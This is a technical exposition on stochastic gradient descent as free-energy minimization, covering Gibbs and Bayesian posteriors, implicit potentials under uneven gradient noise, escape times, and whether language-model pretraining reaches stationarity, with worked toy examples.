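Suppose that many runs start at the minimum of a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions. Their average loss rises from zero to $dT/2$, but their free energy falls throughout. Free energy is a property of the whole ensemble, since a single run has a loss at each moment but no entropy.

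Chaudhari and Soatto applied the theorem to SGD in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* (2017). If the covariance of the single-example gradients is the identity matrix, their temperature is $\eta/(2B)$, which is the value the covariance equation gives when $\sigma^2 = 1$. For minibatches drawn without replacement, they multiply it by $1 - B/N$. The temperature is then zero when the batch is the whole dataset, which is correct because full-batch gradient descent has no noise. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, an implicit potential $\Phi$ replaces the loss in $F$.

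The same process can be steepest descent on different quantities, depending on how distance between distributions is measured, so steepest descent alone does not single out $F$. Jordan and colleagues give an example with a constant loss, where only diffusion remains. Diffusion is steepest descent on negative entropy under the Wasserstein distance, but under the ordinary squared difference between densities it is steepest descent on $\frac{1}{2}\int|\nabla\rho|^2$, which penalizes uneven densities. The argument for the Wasserstein distance is that it measures how far the parameters have to travel.

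The theorem also holds when $Z$ is infinite, so that there is no Gibbs distribution to converge to. It assumes a smooth, non-negative loss whose gradient grows no faster than the loss. If the loss is constant on an unbounded space, for example, the distribution spreads forever and $F$ falls without reaching a minimum. Many networks without weight decay also have an infinite $Z$, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged.

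The free energy $F$ can fall slowly even though it has a single minimum. *Gradient flow of the infinite-volume free energy for lattice systems* (2025) notes that convergence results often rely on the free energy being convex. For this, $F$ must be convex along paths that move probability from place to place, which requires the loss itself to be convex. If the loss has curvature of at least $a > 0$ everywhere, the excess of $F$ over its minimum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2at}$. If the loss has two valleys, $F$ first falls quickly while the runs spread out within each valley. It then falls extremely slowly, because it can fall further only as runs cross the ridge between the valleys.

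### Bayes' rule as an optimization

Bayes' rule has a similar reading. Consider

$$J(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[N L] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p),$$

the expected negative log-likelihood plus the divergence from the prior $p$. Writing out the posterior and rearranging as before gives

$$J(\rho) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid D)\big) - \log p(D).$$

The posterior is therefore the only minimizer, and the minimum is $-\log p(D)$, where $p(D)$ is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) describes this as regularized optimization, in which the first term favors distributions that fit the data and the second penalizes those far from the prior.

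With a flat prior on a bounded space, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$ is minus the entropy plus a constant, so $J/N$ equals $F$ at temperature $1/N$, up to a constant. For any other prior, adding $-\frac{1}{N}\log p(\theta)$ to the loss makes $J = NF$ exactly. If $T$ is not $1/N$, minimizing $\mathbb{E}_\rho[L] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$ gives a tempered posterior.

Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, introduced this reading to statisticians as an argument for Bayes' rule. A good rule for learning, Zellner proposed, should neither lose information nor add any. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are the posterior and $p(D)$. Zellner measured the information in each by an average logarithm and minimized output minus input. The result was Bayes' rule, with a difference of exactly zero. (Zellner's criterion already contains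 $\log p(D)$, which is why its minimum is zero and that of $J$ is not.)

The statisticians who commented on the article disagreed about how convincing its argument was. E. T. Jaynes thought it might persuade people who do not care about logical consistency, the usual justification for Bayes' rule. José Bernardo was not convinced by the measure of information in the likelihood and said the argument is only as strong as that choice. Bruce Hill noted that a standard inequality gives the same mathematics, and doubted that one should always conserve information, since data may suggest a better model.

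Bernardo's objection matters for any argument that something is Bayesian because it minimizes $J$. With a different divergence in the second term, the minimizer would generally not be the posterior. A practical reason to prefer the KL divergence is that, as the textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains, it is the only member of a broad family of divergences that lets one minimize the distance to the posterior without knowing $p(D)$. In SGD with uniform noise, nobody has to choose a divergence, because the diffusion of the parameters produces the entropy term.

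Chaudhari and Soatto note that SGD's free energy contains no prior, which amounts to a uniform one. Practitioners who want a Bayesian network often choose a Gaussian prior and minimize $J$ with SGD, but they point out that SGD's noise adds its own entropy term, which conflicts with the Gaussian prior. They suggest that this conflict is why researchers have resorted to rescaling the divergence term by hand.

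### The free energy of a region

Researchers also use "free energy" for a number that belongs to a part of parameter space. For a region $W$, the regional free energy is

$$F_W = -\log\int_W p(\theta)\,e^{-NL(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The integral is the region's unnormalized posterior mass, so the ratio of region 1's posterior mass to region 2's is $e^{-(F_1 - F_2)}$. A difference of 1 in free energy corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in probability, and a difference of 10 to a factor of 22,000. If $W$ is the whole space, $F_W$ is $-\log p(D)$, which Levine calls the Bayes free energy.

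The two free energies are easy to confuse, but only the distributional one changes during training, as the distribution over runs changes. The regional free energy depends on the data, the prior and the region, so a run can move from a region with high free energy to one with low free energy without changing either value.

They are nevertheless closely related. If we minimize $J$ over only those distributions that stay inside $W$, the same proof shows that the minimum is $F_W$. The regional free energy is thus the lowest value of $J$ that a process confined to the region can reach. Now divide the space into several regions and suppose that the runs have reached equilibrium within each, with a fraction $w_k$ of them in region $k$. Then

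$$J(\rho) = \sum_k w_k\,(F_k + \log w_k).$$

This is smallest when $w_k$ is proportional to $e^{-F_k}$, which gives the posterior masses. Before any run has crossed between regions, the fractions depend on where the runs started, and $J$ stays above its minimum.

Usually one region dominates. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) shows that with $K$ regions, the free energy of the whole is at most $\log K$ below the smallest regional free energy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes this as internal model selection, in which the posterior "selects" the region with the lowest free energy. Here "selects" means only that the posterior mass is concentrated in that region. Whether SGD runs end up in the same region is an empirical question.

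### A narrow basin and a wide one

Suppose that the loss has two flat-bottomed basins and is very high everywhere else. The narrow basin has volume 1 and loss 0, and the wide one has volume 100 and loss 0.02. With a uniform prior, the Gibbs distribution gives the wide basin

$$100\,e^{-0.02/T}$$

times the mass of the narrow one. In the table, the free-energy difference is that of the wide basin minus that of the narrow one, with $1/T$ in place of $N$.

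| Temperature | Free-energy difference | Mass in the wide basin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.6 | 93% | 0.0186 |
| 0.005 | −0.6 | 65% | 0.0129 |
| 0.0043 | 0 | 50% | 0.0100 |
| 0.002 | 5.4 | 0.5% | 0.0001 |

The two basins have equal probability at $T = 0.02/\log 100 \approx 0.0043$. Above this temperature, the wide basin has more probability because of its larger volume, even though every point in it has a higher loss than every point in the narrow one.

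Since the posterior has temperature $1/N$, adding data has the same effect as cooling. With 100 examples the posterior puts 93 percent of its mass in the wide basin, with 500 it puts almost all of it in the narrow one, and the switch comes at about 230. These figures hold the average losses fixed, though in practice the losses also change with the data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) calls such switches Bayesian transitions and derives them for minima where the volume term depends on $N$ through the local learning coefficient. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* warns that the switches make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong, and that the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one that generalizes best.

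SGD and the posterior can concentrate in different basins when their temperatures differ. With a million examples, the posterior assigns almost no probability to the wide basin. In the earlier example of that size, the starting settings of Smith and Le's tuning recipe gave SGD a temperature of 0.005. SGD at equilibrium would minimize $F$ exactly at that temperature, but it would spend 65 percent of its time in the wide basin, so its distribution would differ from the posterior.

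The volumes in the example are modest, but volume ratios become enormous in many dimensions. With a million parameters, one basin has 100 times the volume of another if it is 0.0005 percent wider in each direction. If it is 1 percent wider in each direction, the logarithm of the ratio is about 10,000, and the crossover temperature for the same difference in loss drops to 0.000002. Small differences in width can therefore outweigh differences in loss that a practitioner would notice.

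The time to reach equilibrium is a separate matter. If half of the runs start in each basin, then at $T = 0.01$ the free energy $F$ stays 0.0068 above its minimum until runs begin to cross between basins.

### Fitting a temperature to trained networks

The noise in a real network is uneven, so the theorem for uniform noise does not apply. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether SGD still behaves as if it minimized $F$, with the training loss as the energy and a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

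Their small and large networks were four-layer convolutional networks, 8 and 64 channels wide, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Because the networks contained normalization layers, the researchers rescaled the weights back to a sphere of radius 1 after every step, which kept the effective step size constant. They used batches of 128 and 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1.

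To estimate the entropy, Sadrtdinov and colleagues took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of one run, connected each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the connections. The estimate is

$$S = D\left(\log \ell - \frac{D-1}{D}\log n\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the total length, $n = 1000$, and $D$ is the number of parameters. It is correct at best up to an additive constant, which does not affect the temperature. It also measures how widely one run spreads over that stretch, which can be much less than the spread across independent runs.

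For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature $T$ at which $U - TS$, the average loss minus $T$ times the entropy, was lower for that learning rate than for any other. In the small network, they found such a temperature for every learning rate from 0.00018 to 0.01, and it rose steadily with the learning rate. In the large network, the same was true from 0.001 to 0.0052, only a factor of five. They left out runs that had not settled, runs that were converging to a minimum, and runs at high learning rates, where the weights wander almost at random over the sphere. They found the same pattern with ResNet-18, a deeper image-recognition network, and with CIFAR-100, a dataset with more classes.

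The researchers chose the temperature to minimize the free energy at the observed learning rate, so finding the minimum there does not confirm anything. They can still test whether such a temperature exists. Loss and entropy both rose with the learning rate, and a temperature exists for every learning rate if and only if the curve of loss against entropy is convex. The temperature is the slope of this curve, so convexity also makes it rise with the learning rate. The researchers' two conditions, that the temperature is well defined and that it rises, are therefore a single condition.

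Distributions that do not minimize $F$ can also satisfy this condition. In the two-direction example with curvatures 1 and 10 and noise covariance $C = A$, SGD's distribution has the same width in both directions, so it is not a Gibbs distribution. Its average loss is proportional to the learning rate and its entropy grows with the logarithm of the learning rate, so the curve is convex and the fit succeeds at every rate. The Gibbs distribution with the same average loss has 0.55 more entropy, so its free energy is lower. The fit does not detect this because it compares each distribution only with those SGD produces at other learning rates. A stronger test would predict the temperature from the measured gradient noise, or compare the shape of the distribution with the Gibbs form.

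The temperature that decayed toward zero in the large network at low learning rates was calculated differently, by comparing loss and entropy at successive moments of a single run. If the run has not settled, this is not an equilibrium temperature, but its fall is what one would expect if the noise were disappearing. At zero temperature the free energy is just the loss, and the best distribution is concentrated at a single point.

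Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate the reason with a toy problem on a sphere in three-dimensional space. Each training example is a great circle, and its loss is the squared distance to the plane of that circle. Two great circles always cross, so SGD converges to a crossing point, which fits both examples perfectly. Three great circles generally have no common point, so SGD keeps fluctuating instead of converging.

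It is less certain that the noise vanishes for the large network. During training, the size of the single-batch gradients fell roughly as the 0.78th power of the size of the full gradient, whereas the two should fall in proportion in a network that can fit every example perfectly. The exponent was closer to 1 with smaller training sets. With all 50,000 images, the noise may therefore level off eventually, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that finding out would take an impractical number of steps.

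### A temperature computed from the noise

In a follow-up from November 2025, Sadrtdinov and colleagues computed the temperature from measured gradient noise instead of fitting it. They also allowed the length $r$ of the weight vector to change. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ pulls the weights inward, and they treat it as a pressure $p = \lambda$, with $V = r^2/2$ as the volume. If the noise is uniform, they prove, SGD on a fixed sphere minimizes $F$, and SGD with weight decay minimizes $F + pV$. The length at equilibrium satisfies

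$$pV = \frac{d-1}{2}\,T,$$

which has the form of the law for an ideal gas, a gas whose particles do not interact.

They checked this in a simulation with three parameters, uniform noise and a loss simple enough to give exact formulas. The measured loss and entropy matched the formulas, and the free energy was lowest at or near the expected settings.

To test a real network, the researchers trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters on CIFAR-10. The noise in this network is uneven, and the energy in the theory is the unknown potential $\Phi$, so they could not check whether the network minimizes the free energy. They tested two consequences of the theory instead. One was that the length of the weight vector should be proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$ for a given noise level. The measured length followed this prediction closely except at high learning rates and strong weight decay.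 The researchers call this test a sanity check because the prediction follows from the equation of motion without any thermodynamics.

The other consequence is a Maxwell relation, an identity that thermodynamics imposes on how the entropy varies:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

After smoothing the noisy entropy estimates, they found that it held to within about 3 percent. This is weak evidence that SGD minimizes a free energy, though it is impressive as a measurement. The entropy is the sum of $(d-1)\log r$ and the entropy of the weight vector's direction. The rule for the length alone accounts for the whole right-hand side. The direction contributes nothing to the difference as long as its entropy depends only on the product $\eta\lambda$, which would be true of many distributions that minimize no free energy of this kind.

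The measured noise also complicates the earlier hypothesis that the temperature always rises with the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, the temperature fell as the learning rate increased from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that SGD explores different parts of parameter space at these settings, some with noisier gradients than others. Testing minimization directly in such a network would require knowing $\Phi$, but researchers have explicit formulas for it only in special cases such as linear regression.

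## When gradient noise is uneven or training stops early

Minibatch noise is uneven in real networks, which changes the stationary distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto derived the free energy that SGD lowers in this case. Their result assumes that training lasts long enough to reach the stationary distribution, but much practical training stops earlier.

### The implicit potential

With $T = \eta/(2B)$ and $1/\eta$ steps per unit of time, as before, the continuous-time model is

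$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T\,C(\theta)}\;dW,$$

where $C(\theta)$ is the covariance of the single-example gradients, which Chaudhari and Soatto call the diffusion matrix $D$. The Fokker–Planck equation becomes

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla L + T\,\nabla\cdot(C\rho)\big).$$

Because $C$ is inside the derivatives, probability moves away from regions where the gradient noise is large. For example, in one dimension with a constant loss, the stationary density is proportional to $1/C$.

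Chaudhari and Soatto assume that there is exactly one stationary distribution $\rho_s$, and they define the implicit potential from it:

$$\Phi(\theta) = -T\log\rho_s(\theta),$$

up to a constant. By construction, $\rho_s$ is the Gibbs distribution of $\Phi$. Their main theorem concerns the free energy with $\Phi$ in place of the loss,

$$F(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[\Phi] - T\,H(\rho).$$

$F$ never rises during training, and it reaches its minimum only at $\rho_s$. Up to a constant, $F$ is $T$ times the KL divergence from $\rho$ to $\rho_s$, which falls for any process of this kind that has a stationary distribution. We therefore learn little about SGD from the theorem until we know how $\Phi$ relates to the loss.

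A lemma shows that $\Phi$ equals the loss, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is uniform. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 10 and noise covariance $C = A$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2)$, an elongated bowl, while $\Phi$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, a round one.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured how uneven real noise is by computing $C$ for small networks with about 20,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The rank of $C$ was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of weights, so the noise acted in at most a few hundred directions. The rank counts only eigenvalues above a numerical threshold, which in single precision would be about 0.2 percent of the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues looked almost the same after 20, 40 and 100 percent of training, which Chaudhari and Soatto take as a sign that the noise is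 nearly constant. However, the eigenvectors could have rotated without changing the eigenvalues.

### Two wells with unequal noise

The one-parameter loss $L(\theta) = 0.4\,(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ has two minima, at $-1$ and $1$, with equal depth and curvature and a ridge of height 0.4 between them. Suppose the noise variance $C$ is 1 to the left of the ridge and 4 to the right, and $T = 0.1$.

In one dimension probability cannot circulate, so in the stationary state the flow is zero everywhere: $\rho L' + T\,(C\rho)' = 0$. The solution is

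$$\rho_s(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{C(\theta)}\exp\left(-\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{T\,C(\theta)}\,d\theta\right).$$

The density rises by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.1} = e^4$, or about 55, from the ridge to the bottom of the quiet well. On the noisy side it rises only by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.4} = e$, or about 2.7, and it starts at a quarter of the height because of the factor $1/C$. But the noisy well is about twice as wide. Together these give the quiet well about $2e^3 \approx 40$ times the mass of the noisy one, and numerical integration gives 39. A Gibbs distribution of the loss, at any temperature, would give each well half the mass.

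Lowering $T$ does not remove the difference. The ratio of the masses is about $2e^{0.3/T}$, which is about twenty trillion at $T = 0.01$. In the low-temperature limit, the noisy well would have to be four times as deep as the quiet one to hold a comparable share of the runs.

In this example $\Phi$ depends on the temperature, although Chaudhari and Soatto state that it does not. The formula for $\rho_s$ gives $\Phi = \int L'/C\,d\theta + T\log C$. $\Phi$ is higher at the bottom of the noisy well than at the bottom of the quiet well, by 0.44 at $T = 0.1$ and by 0.31 at $T = 0.01$. So when the noise varies from place to place, changing the learning rate can change the implicit potential as well as the temperature.

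### The most visited minimum

For losses with many minima, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* derives the share of time that SGD spends near each one in the limit of small learning rates. The method is large deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events. It assigns a cost to every path through parameter space, and SGD follows a path with probability of about $e^{-\text{cost}/\eta}$. For uniform Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the cost is

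$$\int\frac{|\dot\theta + \nabla L|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt.$$

A path that follows the negative gradient, $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$, has zero action. Following the same path in reverse, with $\dot\theta = \nabla L$, gives an action of $2/\sigma^2$ times the increase in loss.

Each minimum then has an energy $E$, which is the smallest total weight of any set of moves that connects all other critical points (points where the gradient is zero) to it. Less likely moves have larger weights. The probability that SGD is near a minimum is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/\eta}$. If the noise is uniform, $E$ is $2L/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so SGD visits the lowest minimum most often.

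In the two-well example, moving from the noisy well to the quiet one takes an energy of $2\times 0.4/4 = 0.2$, while the opposite move takes 0.8. With batches of one example, $\eta = 2T$, so the energy difference of 0.6 gives a probability ratio of $e^{0.6/\eta} = e^{0.3/T}$, with the same exponent found above. If the noisy well is made slightly deeper, SGD still spends nearly all its time in the quiet well, even though the quiet well is no longer the global minimum.

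The same paper proves that SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near critical points. It also proves that, for every saddle point, SGD visits some minimum exponentially more often than that saddle point. In a simulation on a two-variable test function with nine critical points, the distribution of 1,000 samples resembled the predicted one.

It also considers noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, as earlier experiments found in deep networks. Depth then matters only through the logarithm of the loss, while curvature matters directly, so SGD can visit a flat minimum most often even if it isn't the deepest. In one dimension, the logarithm comes from setting $C = \kappa L$, which turns the integral in the exponent into $(\log L)/(\kappa T)$ and makes the stationary density proportional to $L^{-1-1/(\kappa T)}$. If the loss reaches zero, this density has infinite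 mass near the minimum, and SGD collapses onto it.

These theorems require some noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise does not meet this requirement when a network has more parameters than training examples, or at a minimum that fits every example perfectly.

### Waiting times

A distribution over minima matters in practice only if SGD runs long enough to reach it. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected number of steps before SGD first reaches a global minimum grows like $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ depends on the starting point, the shape of the loss and the noise.

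They illustrate this with a two-variable function that has three minima in a row, the global one on the left. Runs start near the middle minimum. Some go directly to the global minimum, but others first fall into the right-hand minimum, which is deeper than the middle one and harder to leave. These slower runs determine the average time, so $E$ is $2/\sigma^2$ times the increase in the function from the right-hand minimum to the pass that leads to the global one. In simulations with 500 runs per learning rate, the average time grew exponentially with $1/\eta$ at close to the predicted rate.

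In the two-well example, the time to leave a well is roughly its relaxation time multiplied by the exponential of the barrier divided by the local temperature. The exponential factor for the quiet well is about 55 at $T = 0.1$ and $2\times 10^{17}$ at $T = 0.01$. For the noisy well, it is 2.7 and 22,000 at the same temperatures. At the lower temperature, runs can move from the noisy well to the quiet one within a feasible time, but they will practically never cross the other way.

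Noise proportional to the loss also changes the barrier to escaping a minimum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a 2022 result by Mori and colleagues for mean-square loss, in which the escape rate depends on the difference between the logarithms of the losses at the ridge and the minimum. A ridge with loss 1 around a minimum with loss 0.1 is then as hard to cross as a ridge with loss 0.01 around a minimum with loss 0.001. Under uniform noise at a fixed temperature, the second barrier would be a hundred times lower than the first.

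### Steady states with a current

With two or more parameters, a distribution can be stationary while probability keeps flowing, provided each region gains as much probability as it loses. Helias and colleagues derive the Gibbs distribution from the stricter condition that the flow is zero everywhere, which physicists call detailed balance. A distribution that is stationary without detailed balance is called a non-equilibrium steady state.

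For a quadratic loss with constant noise, there is a current whenever the curvature matrix $A$ and the noise covariance $C$ have different principal directions. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix},\qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving the covariance equation gives a stationary Gaussian with variances $T$ and $0.1\,T$ and covariance $0.09\,T$. The velocity of the probability flow at $\theta$ is

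$$v = \begin{pmatrix}-0.41 & 4.46\\ -0.45 & 0.41\end{pmatrix}\theta.$$

The current circles the minimum along ellipses of equal density, once in about 4.7 units of time. No single run traces these ellipses, because a run's position loses correlation with its earlier position within about one unit of time. The current is only a slight average tendency to move in one direction around the minimum.

The Bayesian interpretation fails when the implicit potential $\Phi$ has the wrong shape, whether or not there is a current. When $C = A$, there is no current, but $\Phi$ still differs from the loss. A process with a current can also sample perfectly from the Bayesian posterior. Chaudhari and Soatto point out that designers of sampling algorithms deliberately add circulating forces because these can speed up convergence without changing the stationary distribution.

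In their general analysis, Chaudhari and Soatto separate out the circulating part of the force, $j$, and assume that its divergence is zero. They illustrate it with the potential

$$\Phi = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1^2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2,$$

which has wells at $(\pm 1, 0)$. They keep the noise uniform and add circulating forces of different strengths to the downhill force $-\nabla\Phi$. All the resulting processes have the same stationary distribution. As the circulation grows, the points where the total force is zero move away from the bottoms of the wells, and at high strength the force drives the parameters in closed loops around the saddle point between them.

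The example shows that the zeros of a force field may not indicate where its stationary distribution is concentrated. It does not show that SGD behaves this way, because the average force in SGD is always the gradient of a loss, and the force in the example is not once it includes any circulation. The theorem also assumes that the circulating force has zero divergence, but in the example its divergence is nonzero at most points. The distribution is still stationary and the free energy still falls, so the theorem does not need that assumption.

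Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation in a small network with 16 hidden units, which they trained on 30,000 reduced images of digits for 100,000 epochs. They saved the weights after every epoch and discarded the first 1,000 epochs. The changes in the weights contained low-frequency components, and the weights remained correlated over very long times. The full gradient also stayed large and fell only by about a factor of three over the whole run. They interpret these results as evidence that the weights move in closed loops.

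There are simpler explanations. Slow relaxation in flat directions also keeps weights correlated over long times, and a network that is still slowly improving produces low-frequency changes. A current also does not have to cause oscillations. In the two-parameter example above, each parameter's correlation with its own earlier values decays exponentially, without oscillating. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of loops, although it is good evidence that the weights do not move by independent random steps.

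### A small network with an exact solution

Explicit stationary distributions for uneven noise are rare. Huang and Deng single out one for diagonal linear networks, in which each output weight multiplies a single chain of input weights. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) derived it in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using the continuous-time model with the full noise covariance.

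The smallest case with a hidden layer predicts $y$ from $x$ as $uwx$, with loss $(uwx - y)^2$. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ changes nothing, so the best solutions form a curve along which $uw$ is constant. Let $g$ be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product $uw$. The gradients for $u$ and $w$ are then $wg$ and $ug$, and a single SGD step gives

$$u_{t+1}^2 - w_{t+1}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,(u_t^2 - w_t^2).$$

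This identity is exact. If the data are noisy, $g$ keeps fluctuating even at the best product, so at a small learning rate the difference shrinks to zero and SGD ends up with $|u| = |w|$. Full-batch gradient descent nearly preserves the difference because $g$ vanishes at the minimum. Uniform noise makes the parameters wander along the curve without limit.

The Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole plane, but SGD's stationary distribution lies on a line. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between them is therefore infinite in both directions, and they advise removing such symmetries from the loss before using SGD for Bayesian inference. The result rules out the claim that SGD samples the posterior over this network's parameters. It is weaker evidence against the claim that SGD samples the posterior over functions, because every point on the curve gives the same function.

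The distribution of the product $v = uw$ is also unusual. Suppose that $y = x + \epsilon$, where $x$ and $\epsilon$ are independent standard normal variables, so the best product is 1. For small learning rates, the most probable product under SGD is about $1 - 3\eta/B$, which is 0.97 at $\eta/B = 0.01$. If $\eta/B$ exceeds 1/3, the only stationary solution is $u = w = 0$ and the network learns nothing, although the continuous-time model may be inaccurate for such large steps. As $\eta/B$ approaches 1/3, the fluctuations of the parameters shrink to zero, whereas more noise would normally widen the distribution. A network that starts at zero stays there at any learning rate, so the stationary distribution is not unique and the process is not ergodic.

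*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies the strength of each independent component of the function that a deeper linear network computes. Without label noise, the stationary distribution of each strength is a single point, as with full-batch gradient descent. With label noise, the distribution after a finite training time resembles a Gibbs distribution, but the paper conjectures that this distribution also eventually collapses to a point.

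### Limits of the continuous-time model

Most of these results replace SGD's steps with continuous motion. One source of error is the length of the steps. Huang and Deng explain that full-batch gradient descent with a finite learning rate follows the continuous path of a slightly different loss,

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,|\nabla L|^2,$$

up to higher-order corrections. The extra term penalizes steep regions, and the simplest continuous-time model omits it. Li, Malladi and Arora devoted *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021) to the question of when such models apply. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites a direct comparison of SGD's path with a finely discretized version of the model, which examined possible deviations at large ratios of learning rate to batch size. A large ratio is also what makes the noise important in the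 first place.

Over any fixed period, the error of the continuous-time model vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero. But the time needed to reach the stationary distribution grows exponentially with $1/\eta$, so the error can accumulate over exponentially many steps. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* therefore analyses the discrete steps directly. Studies of a single valley avoid this problem because SGD relaxes much faster within a valley.

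The dispute over heavy-tailed noise involves two quantities, the noise in a single step and the stationary distribution of the parameters. Gaussian noise that grows with the distance from the minimum can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of parameters. The noise grows this way in linear regression because a larger error in the weight makes the single-example gradients differ more. For one weight and standard normal inputs, the formula of Ziyin and colleagues gives a density that falls like $|v|^{-7}$ at $\eta/B = 0.1$, much more slowly than any Gaussian. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that heavy tails related to the step size appear in a continuous-time model of least-squares regression.

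Huang and Deng note that if single steps do have heavy tails, the time SGD takes to leave a valley depends more on the valley's width than on the height of its rim. In language models, however, some researchers attribute heavy-tailed gradients to the very unequal frequencies of words rather than to SGD itself.

### Whether pretraining comes near stationarity

Developers usually pretrain a large language model with a decaying learning rate and roughly one pass through the data. How close this comes to stationarity depends on the direction in parameter space. In a direction with curvature $a$, SGD relaxes over about $1/(\eta a)$ steps. One pass takes $N/B$ steps, and with uniform noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the learning rate that matches the posterior is $2B/(N\sigma^2)$. At that rate, one pass lasts

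$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{2B}{N\sigma^2}\cdot a = \frac{2a}{\sigma^2}$$

relaxation times, however large the dataset or the batch. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, a direction with curvature 10 has time to settle, but one with curvature 0.01 hardly moves. A higher learning rate would allow the flatter direction to settle, but at a temperature above the posterior's.

Several recent studies describe pretraining in this way, with fast directions close to equilibrium while slow ones still drift. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the loss as a river at the bottom of a valley. The position across the valley, $x$, changes quickly and the position along the river, $y$, changes slowly. Near the river the loss is

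$$L(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)\,x^2,$$

where $c$ is the height of the river and $a$ is the curvature of the valley. With $y$ held fixed, $x$ settles into a Gaussian.

The fluctuations across the valley also push $y$, with an average force of $-\frac{1}{2}a'(y)\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. If the noise is uniform and the temperature is $T$, then $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = T/a$, and the force is the same as if the loss contained an extra term $\frac{T}{2}\log a(y)$, which is the free-energy penalty for a narrow valley. A run can therefore be biased towards wide valleys long before the whole run is stationary, if its fast directions are in equilibrium.

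If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ is the same everywhere, and the extra term is proportional to $a(y)$. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* cites a result of this kind, in which SGD reaches a continuous set of minima and then keeps moving along it toward points where the sum of curvatures is smaller. Both kinds of noise push SGD toward wide valleys, but only uniform noise produces the logarithmic penalty that appears in the posterior.

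Even the fast directions take time to reach equilibrium. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the river-and-valley model to explain a common schedule in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for a long time and then decays. After the rise, the fast direction, which runs across the valley, is not yet in equilibrium, so the constant phase must last long enough for it to get there. The decay must then be slow enough to keep the fast direction in equilibrium, while the slow direction lags behind.

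*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) proves this separation for a simplified model of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words. When the model's weights are a product of two separately trained factors, certain averages settle quickly and then follow the slowly changing covariance of the weights. The proof applies to SGD that uses each example only once, and it requires strong regularization and a very small learning rate.

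*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports similar evidence from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of ten at two points in training. They interpreted the falls in loss that followed as the model moving from one quasi-equilibrium to another with less noise. They tracked the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix amplifies different inputs. Singular values can stay nearly constant while the weights drift, so the experiment does not show that the parameters were stationary.

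A decaying learning rate also leaves different directions at different temperatures. Suppose that the rate falls linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero over $M$ steps in a quadratic valley with constant uniform noise. If $a\eta_0 M$ is much larger than 1, the final variance in a direction with curvature $a$ is what a constant learning rate of

$$0.89\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta_0}{aM}}$$

would have produced. For $\eta_0 = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, this equivalent rate is 0.00028 for a curvature of 1 and 0.0028 for a curvature of 0.01. The flatter direction thus ends up ten times as hot. Directions with a curvature well below 0.001 barely respond to the decay at all. Even with perfectly uniform noise, the final parameters then follow no single Gibbs distribution of the loss.

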